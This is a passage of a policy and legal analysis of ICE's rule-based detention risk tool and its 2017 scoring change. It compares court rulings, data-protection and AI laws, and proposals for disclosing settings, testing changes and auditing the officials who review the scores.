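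ICE acted more openly in July 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants* describes a written instruction that many detainees were no longer eligible for bond hearings. Anyone could read and contest its legal claim. About nine months later, in April 2026, a federal appeals court in New York had rejected the policy, as Montoya-Galvez (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*. Nearly three years passed between the software change of June 2017 and the first injunction. A court can deal more quickly with a policy that an agency acknowledges, but secrecy explains only part of the difference, because the memo also affected far more people and attracted many more lawsuits.

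Judges disagree about how strictly courts should hold a new administration to such constraints. In a separate case about a consent decree (a court-approved settlement) that restricts ICE in Chicago, WJPF reports that a dissenting judge thought one administration can't permanently bind the next in a democracy. The majority answered that the decree merely required ICE to follow federal law. The same reasoning applies in New York, where the statute and the regulation require individual decisions, and a new president can't remove that requirement by changing the software.

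### Loomis: a secret score with written warnings

American criminal courts have required less of the person who uses a score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included high risk ratings from COMPAS, a commercial tool developed by Northpointe. The company treated the tool's weights as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how it had produced the ratings.

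The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the score must carry written warnings that, among other things, the developer keeps the method secret, nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders, and such tools need constant monitoring.

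A judge can nearly always meet the requirement for independent reasons by finding other reasons in the criminal file. The trial judge in this case said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. If that is true, the score was unnecessary. But he may have been mistaken about its influence on him, and his written reasons would not have revealed the mistake. ICE's worksheets have a similar weakness, since an officer can record a person's criminal charge as the reason for a decision the office would have made anyway.

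The warnings are also general, and would stay the same if Northpointe changed a weight or a threshold. A judge who has read them knows to be cautious, but not whether a particular score is too high. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a serious problem in the case.

### European courts look at how strongly people rely on the score

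Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An agency might expect to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision, but a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The court worried that if it accepted this argument, nobody would owe the woman an explanation, because the bank did not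 know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would claim that it had decided nothing.

European law does not govern ICE, but ICE's records show how awkward the European test could be when applied to a government tool. The lopsided overrides before June 2017 suggest that officers drew strongly on the tool only when it recommended detention. A court might therefore treat a "detain" output as the decision and a "release" output as advice.

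Officers who usually agree with a score aren't necessarily relying on it heavily. Spanish police usually kept VioGén's result, but they may have reached the same conclusion themselves. There was less doubt about reliance in the SCHUFA case, because the bank could hardly have reached the same figure by itself. A separate EU directive covers data that police use to prevent or investigate crime, and it also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

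In February 2025, the court ruled on a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh her interest against the company's.

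That standard would suit a points-based tool well. An agency could tell a detained man how many points his entry had added, how many his family and address had taken off, and what his risk level would have been without the entry points. Because the explanation has to describe the method applied, the agency would also need to know which settings were in force on the day of the decision. But the right belongs to the person affected and does not entitle the officer who signs the decision to the same information.

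### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new test, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count. The Act also relaxes the restrictions on most automated decisions, as long as people can get information about the decision, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

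The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, much of which predates the Act, explains in more detail what the word requires. Reviewers must actively check a recommendation instead of applying it routinely. They should have the authority and competence to reject it, and they should consider all the available information as well as factors that the system left out. European data protection authorities had already warned in their 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement.

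A New York supervisor would meet the authority requirement, but competence is more doubtful. A supervisor who thinks "high flight risk" is a prediction, when it mostly records an unlawful entry, can't weigh it properly against a stable job or a sick child. That is a good argument for treating knowledge of the settings as part of meaningful involvement, but neither the Act nor this guidance clearly requires an agency to tell reviewers whenever a setting changes.

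The EDPS suggests a simpler approach in its 2025 paper, which it says is not a legal interpretation. Where officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should presume that the system is making the decisions and set up oversight accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but often followed the rating. Under this presumption, a court would not have to guess what each officer was thinking. The presumption would also apply to officers who had agreed with the tool after careful thought, but this seems a minor drawback because they would keep all their authority.

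### The EU's AI Act

Three articles of the EU's AI Act concern the reviewing officer. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include some tools for policing, migration and access to public benefits.

- Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the result.
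- Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.
- Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a decision based on the system's output a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

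Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills a gap in Article 22 of the GDPR, because it can apply when a human really made the decision. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act come closer than the other laws to requiring the officer to understand the tool. They arguably imply a duty to give notice of important changes, though neither states it explicitly.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as policing and migration, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the same high-risk category, so it probably has little practical effect before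 those dates.

The Act may also not cover the simplest tools. Its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, which fairly describes a points table like ICE's. The EDPS paper deliberately covers rule-based systems as well as AI. For an officer who can't see the settings, it makes no difference whether a person or a machine-learning program chose the 14 points.

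### Who answers for the result

It is fair to hold the officer who signs a decision responsible for what they could have checked. If the file contains proof that a court dismissed a charge, and the officer detains someone because of that charge, the officer is partly at fault, whatever the tool recommended. It isn't fair to hold the officer responsible for a hidden error in the tool's scoring, or for the apparent coding mistake in the mandatory detention module.

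An officer may have the legal authority to override a system but little practical freedom to do so. The EDPS observes that people may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. A supervisor could also reverse an ICE officer's decision to release someone. In that case, the officer has used all the authority available and should not share the blame for the detention.

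The supervisors have less of an excuse. In 2018, those in New York detained nearly everyone whom the tool had rated low-risk on both scales and left for them to decide, though no threshold or hidden weight forced them to. They may have been following orders, but they would still share responsibility with whoever gave those orders.

The people who configured the tool have been held least accountable, although they had the most control. They decided that an unlawful entry decades ago should count as heavily as a recent one and that no combination of facts should lead to a release recommendation. Yet the injunction named the director of the New York office, who used a national tool that headquarters had programmed. The settlement gave his officers new forms and training but left headquarters free to change the tool again. The plaintiffs had asked the court to restore the settings from before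 June 2017, which would have put the duty on the people who could change them.

A vendor should answer for the parts of a tool that it designs and keeps secret. In *Loomis*, Northpointe could withhold the weights while the judge remained responsible for the sentence, so the company that knew most about the score owed the defendant no explanation. The AI Act would put more duties on developers. It also treats an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its developer, though moving a threshold that the vendor designed to be adjustable might not count. Responsibility is divided more clearly with the PSA, because the tool's developers fix the points and each local court system chooses what action to attach to them.

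Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human nearest to a complex automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and those who built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room appeared to show that a valve had closed, when it showed only that the machinery had received the signal to close it. Early accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

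ICE's "high flight risk" label resembles that light. Staff could reasonably think it described the person, when it largely reflected the new scoring rule. Elish's idea fits officers well when an error depends on the label. Even full power to override is of little use to an officer who has no reason to suspect a mistake. The idea doesn't fit the supervisors who saw two low ratings and no recommendation, knew they could release the person, and chose detention.

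The New York case also differs from her pattern in who took the blame. The plaintiffs sued the agency and its leaders, and federal courts could not review the officers' individual decisions. ICE's lawyers cited the officers' authority to argue that no policy existed, so the officers' role protected the system, but they were not blamed for its faults. Meanwhile, the people in custody suffered from the delay. If ICE had defended the settings as its own policy in 2020, the court could have examined them directly, including whether an old unlawful entry helps predict whether someone will miss a hearing.

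## Disclosing the settings, and the alternatives to disclosure

ICE told its field offices about the June 2017 change but not the public. If it had published the new settings, lawyers could have challenged them in 2017. Publication is less likely to have changed officers' decisions, because New York's officers kept detaining almost everyone even under a settlement that required ICE to tell them release was still available. Publication would therefore mainly help people outside the agency, and improving officers' decisions probably requires other remedies too.

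### Why a setting resembles a rule

Under American administrative law, an agency owes a person notice and a chance to be heard when it decides their case, and it usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them when it makes a rule for everyone. Automated systems do both at once, and Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that agencies then follow neither procedure properly. Programmers routinely alter a rule's substance when they turn it into code, as happened with Colorado's public-benefits system, and the altered rule applies to every claimant without any public debate.

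Federal law defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. Citron points out that courts also look at what an agency does, and she relies on the ruling about a schedule of fines that Hellerstein later cited against ICE. By the same reasoning, a setting that an agency applies to hundreds of thousands of people could count as a rule. The argument fits ICE's changes better than it fits a programming mistake, because ICE made them on purpose.

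ICE could argue that it has no duty to take comments, because the duty does not cover statements that merely guide staff and a supervisor can override a recommendation. Citron argues that nobody can tell whether a change guides staff or binds them while the code stays hidden. Once the records are public, override rates help show which it does. By that measure, a recommendation to detain came close to binding ICE's staff, but a recommendation to release did not. Even when an agency does not have to take comments, freedom-of-information law generally requires it to publish its policy statements and interpretations.

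Her more practical argument is about cost. Courts decide how much procedure a person is due partly by weighing its cost against the mistakes it would prevent. Hiring an expert to decipher a computer system for one claimant is expensive, so a court will probably refuse, even though the same analysis could correct thousands of other decisions. Publication spreads that cost, because one lawyer who found an error like the one in ICE's mandatory detention module could raise it for everyone.

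Publishing the files requires few resources. The public archive that Evans and Koulish created includes a spreadsheet of rules that is 104 kilobytes, smaller than a typical photograph.

Hausman's more modest proposal, which he offers as one possible implication of his findings, is that agencies should be as open about policy changes made through software as about any others. His estimate supports the premise that such changes matter, but it does not show that openness would have prevented the fall in releases.

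In a draft from February 2020, Evans and Koulish called for three reforms: the tool should use established signs of flight and danger, DHS should re-evaluate it against outcomes, and judges, advocates and detained people should be able to challenge its assessments. The case for a right of challenge does not depend on their call to abolish immigration detention. For example, a lawyer who knows that six months at one address lowers the score can submit a client's lease as evidence.

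In a student article, Chugh (2022) proposes rebuilding the tool around factors that clearly affect whether someone returns to court, and giving immigration judges a role. Rebuilding the tool would address badly chosen factors, which disclosure alone would leave in place.

### What to disclose, and to whom

An agency can disclose the settings that apply to everyone and the result for one person. A detained man needs his result to find out whether an officer entered the wrong conviction, and the settings to understand why that conviction mattered.

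| What the agency discloses | What a reader can do with it | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Avoid counting a fact twice and see what the tool leaves out | Officers, detained people |
| Points and thresholds | Work out which fact decided the level | Lawyers, judges, auditors |
| Table of recommendations | See whether any set of facts can lead to release | Officers, lawyers, the public |
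| Error rates for each level | Judge how much weight a "high" rating deserves | Officers, judges |
| Change log | Separate a new policy from a change in officers or cases | Auditors, researchers |
| The person's inputs, result and version number | Correct a fact or challenge the rule behind it | Detained people, lawyers, judges |

Error rates would be the hardest item to supply. DHS released none for ICE's tool and may never have collected any. An agency that has no error rates should say so on the form, so that a judge who reads "high flight risk" also knows that the rating's accuracy is unknown.

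The change log is most useful when it can be matched to individual cases. If each printout includes a version number, an auditor can find everyone assessed under a faulty setting. Without that number, ICE could correct a mistake but would struggle to identify the people affected.

Officers should get less material than auditors. In the experiments on pricing flats, a warning about the particular case helped more than showing the formula did. For an officer, the best equivalent is probably a line beside the rating with the deciding fact, such as "14 points for unlawful entry in 1998; without them, low". The full table can be linked.

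Staff do need to know that an automatic function exists. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software could push the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little information and training to override it reliably, which contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. An immigration officer has far more time to act than a pilot, but gets no warning when the tool scores someone wrongly.

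### A notice for the June 2017 change

ICE could have described the change on one page. The notice below is an invented example based on Hausman's article, the New York litigation and the earlier scoring rules.

| Item | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| From when | All assessments run from 5 June 2017. |
| Recommendations | The tool no longer recommends release for anyone. It recommends detention without bond or leaves the decision to a supervisor. We expect it to leave about two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. |
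| Flight-risk points | Every unlawful entry now adds 14 points. Until now, an entry before 2014 added none and an unknown date added 1. |
| Reason | To bring the recommendations into line with the President's executive orders. |
| Evidence | [Data on missed hearings that support the new points, or a statement that the agency has none.] |
| People affected | Those at low risk on both scales, who could previously get a release recommendation. Those who entered unlawfully before 2014 or on an unknown date, many of whom will now have a high flight-risk rating. |
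| Example | A man entered unlawfully in 1998, and his family and home lower his score by 3 points. Last week he scored −3, which is low. Today he scores 11, which is high. |
| Your authority | Where the law permits release, you may still release the person or set a bond. You must decide each case individually. |
| Responsible official | [Name, version number and link to the full scoring table.] |

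The line on evidence would probably have caused the most trouble inside the agency. If ICE had data showing that people with old unlawful entries often missed hearings, the notice would have strengthened its case. If it had none, officers would have known that "high flight risk" partly reflected a policy, and lawyers could have asked whether the law allows detention on that ground.

The example helps an officer more than the list of points does, because it shows a man's rating changing when nothing about him has changed. It would also help a supervisor who meets such a man six months later and has forgotten the notice. ICE could repeat the explanation on the screen for each affected person instead of relying on one e-mail.

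A notice that corrects a mistake should also list the people the mistake affected. If ICE removed protection-order violations from the mandatory detention module, for example, the change would help only people assessed afterwards. Someone would still have to find those already in custody and reconsider their cases.

### What public registers require

Several governments publish information about the tools they use. Most of these disclosures describe a tool at one point in time, so they are of limited help after an agency changes a threshold.

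Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* comes closest to tracking changes. It requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they use a system, and to update it when the system's functions or scope change. It also requires training for staff who review the system and, for high-risk systems, a final decision made by a person. A department could still argue that moving a threshold changes neither function nor scope, and the directive does not explicitly require it to tell each officer about a new setting.

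Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies describe what a tool does, what data it uses and how officials use its output. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, with exemptions for matters such as national security. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that departments had published only 33 records by that January. The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, but no law then required agencies to use it, so an agency could be using a tool that did not appear there.

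An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires most US federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. It also requires testing before deployment, monitoring and staff training for "high-impact" uses. But the memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so ICE's detention tool probably falls outside the inventory, however many people it affects. A yearly entry would also come too late to help an officer interpret a new setting when it takes effect.

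None of the four schemes clearly requires an agency to send officers a dated notice whenever a point or threshold changes. An agency could comply with a public register while its staff worked from an outdated guide.

### Gaming, secrecy and authority

Agencies worry that people who know the rules will manipulate the result, as some unemployed people in Poland did by adjusting their interview answers. The danger depends on the factor. A man can't change the year he crossed the border or erase a conviction, and although he can invent an address, an officer can ask for proof. He can also hire a lawyer or move in with relatives to lower his score, which is harmless if doing so makes him more likely to attend his hearings. The PSA's developers publish all its points, and courts continue to use it.

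Officers can game a tool too. An officer who knows that a person is 2 points short of "high" may look harder for a reason to add those points, and ICE's broad definition of gang affiliation could provide one. This is a drawback of showing officers the exact thresholds. A log of answers that officers changed before accepting a result would help detect this gaming.

Security can justify withholding some factors, particularly those meant to detect terrorism, though an independent auditor or a judge could still examine them in private. Claims of client confidentiality deserve more suspicion. According to Citron, the Texas health agency refused to release the data model of its benefits system, and the state's attorney general agreed in 2004 that release would expose client information. But the rules that decide eligibility contain no client's details, as Citron points out. The trade-secret argument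 is stronger when a private company wrote the code, but it fails when the agency's own staff wrote it, as they did with Colorado's decision tables. An agency that buys a tool can avoid the dispute by requiring publication in the contract.

The objection that knowledge is useless without authority is harder to answer. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. More information would not have given the group that power. When the Royal Statistical Society offered help, it faced demands for non-disclosure agreements.

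ICE's supervisors formally had the power that those advisers lacked. But a supervisor who fears blame for a release, or whose managers want detention, may understand every point in the score and still sign off on detention. Disclosure helps that supervisor only if the agency also protects people who reasonably override the score.

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) is a report on public benefits for the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. It calls for reviewers with time, relevant information, training and real power to overturn a decision. It also recommends involving benefit recipients in choosing, designing and overseeing a system, and giving someone the power to suspend the system altogether.

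The report acknowledges that little research shows what good oversight looks like in practice, and that nobody yet knows what the training should contain. Yet it asserts that human oversight improves outcomes and reduces bias, citing Green's article, which argues that most of the evidence suggests the opposite. The report's recommendations are sensible conditions for a fair test of human review, but they don't show that review will work.

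### Testing a change before it takes effect

Before changing a setting, an agency can run the old and new versions on the same recent cases and list every person whose result differs. It doesn't need to know what happened to those people later. In New York, rerunning the 1,003 assessments from the first five months of 2017 would have shown that 148 people would lose a release recommendation, and how many would move from low to high flight risk because of an old entry.

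A replay, which reruns a tool on old cases, addresses the danger that officials approve a change without understanding its effect, such as the combined effect of ICE's two changes to drug possession cases in 2014. Researchers in Allegheny showed that a replay is feasible by recalculating the faulty scores. But a replay can't show which version is right, and an agency that wants more detention may welcome a result showing that a change would detain more people.

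The agency has to check a new setting against outcomes to find out whether it predicts anything. For the 14 points, it could compare people released after an old unlawful entry with other released people who had similar ties and records. If the two groups attended their hearings equally often, the points would have no basis.

The comparison needs a fair number of released people. With miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, the standard error of the difference is:

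$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Suppose 10% of one group and 15% of another miss a hearing. With 400 people in each group, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so the 5-point gap is just large enough to distinguish from chance. ICE's New York office released roughly 140 people between June 2017 and September 2019. If they split into two equal groups, the standard error would be about 5.6 points, which is larger than the gap. An office that detains almost everyone therefore loses the evidence that could show it was detaining the wrong people. ICE could pool data from other offices, but people released under such a strict policy may be unusually safe.

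Citron identifies a related problem with agencies that correct only one kind of error, which makes their tools steadily more one-sided. If a terrorist gets past a screening system, officials study the failure, but if the system flags a four-year-old, they probably don't. ICE runs the same risk because its records show mistaken releases but not unnecessary detentions.

Evans and Koulish contrast ICE's secrecy with the First Step Act, the American law that requires transparency, validation, annual evaluation and public review of bias for the risk tool used in federal prisons. Many scholars, they add, doubt that such scrutiny is enough to overcome racial bias or mass incarceration, but it has at least given those scholars data to work with.

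### Testing and auditing the reviewers

Validating a tool doesn't show whether the officers who review its scores catch mistakes. An agency can measure that in training by giving officers constructed files with known errors. It could also mix these files into ordinary work, so that officers don't know which ones are tests, as long as someone removes them before they affect a real person.

Small tests give only a rough estimate, though. If officers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 60%, but the plausible range runs from about 40% to 80%. With 100 files, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. The files should also include sound recommendations, so that officers can't do well by rejecting everything. The method works best for factual errors and badly for questions on which careful officers may disagree, such as how much weight to give a sick child.

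No agency covered here has shown that planted cases improve detention decisions. Planted cases would reveal poor review, but managers would still have to act on the result. An office whose managers prefer detention could pass a test about dismissed charges and still refuse to release anyone.

If officers had to do the same paperwork to accept a recommendation as to override it, they would have one less reason to accept a doubtful one. There is some evidence that paperwork changes behaviour. Hausman cites a study by Mummolo, which found that after New York City's police began to require more documentation for street stops, officers made fewer stops and a larger share of their searches found contraband. The extra paperwork seems to have discouraged the weakest stops.

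ICE's worksheets in New York had no such effect, perhaps because at first nobody had the job of reviewing them. The contrast suggests that a form works when officers expect someone to read it and question a weak reason. ICE could ask for a specific explanation whenever an officer detains a person with two low ratings. Someone outside the office could then read a sample of these explanations.

Outside audits are best at finding faults that neither officers nor managers have a reason to look for. An auditor with a standing right of access could have checked ICE's mandatory detention list in the first month. Without that right, an auditor depends on the agency's consent, which Eticas never got from Spain's interior ministry.

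An audit can also overlook unnecessary detentions. The DHS Inspector General's 2024 recommendations would make ICE's process more orderly, but they would not show whether ICE had detained people it could safely have released. A balanced audit would sample both detentions and releases, and check the settings as well as the paperwork.

### Making the agency prove that oversight works

Green thinks reforms of this kind start too late. He would require an agency to justify a tool before using it and to show that its reviewers can do what the agency claims. None of the 41 policies he surveyed requires testing people and the algorithm together before deployment.

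The first question in his scheme is whether the tool should exist. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool, and he mentions calls to ban facial recognition and predictive policing. For the rest, the agency would ask how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. A trustworthy algorithm may take over decisions that need little discretion. In the mixed cases, the agency would have to show by experiment that the tool helps.

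Those experiments would start with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and then move to laboratory tests with the officials who would use the tool. If the results were good and a public body approved the agency's written case, the agency could adopt the tool and keep monitoring overrides, for instance for racial disparities. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. For federal agencies, he proposes the notice-and-comment process, which Citron says they can avoid by using software.

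ICE's tool would probably fail the first stage, because detention depends heavily on individual circumstances and DHS released nothing to show that the scores were accurate. Under Green's scheme, people would then decide without the tool. But this might not help detained people much, because ICE's supervisors were often stricter than the tool. Green stresses that removing an algorithm does not mean accepting unchecked discretion, so ICE would need other limits on its supervisors.

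Laboratory tests would have limits too, because they could show whether officers notice a dismissed charge but could not easily reproduce the pressure from a manager who wants more detention. The agency also has to define success. Green mentions accuracy and fairness as common measures, but an administration that wanted fewer releases could call the June 2017 change an improvement because it reduced releases. Requiring public approval would make the administration disclose that aim, though approval alone could not make an unlawful aim lawful.

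He also worries that if reviewers became good at catching errors, an agency could use their success to defend a tool that was unjust even when it worked. Better testing doesn't remove this worry. For someone who opposes immigration detention altogether, as Evans and Koulish do, a more accurate detention tool might only make the practice harder to end, though someone who accepts detention for people who are dangerous or likely to abscond would see it as progress.

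Judged against ICE's history, the most serious gap is that Green concentrates on the decision to adopt a tool. The 2012 version could have passed every test, and ICE could still have made all its later changes without further testing. A requirement to prove that oversight works would have to apply to important changes as well. Rerunning recent cases with a new setting could help to decide which changes are important. If the recommendation changed in more than, say, 1% of those cases, the agency would need fresh evidence and approval before using the setting. Urgent corrections, such as removing a ground for mandatory detention that Congress never enacted, could take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards.
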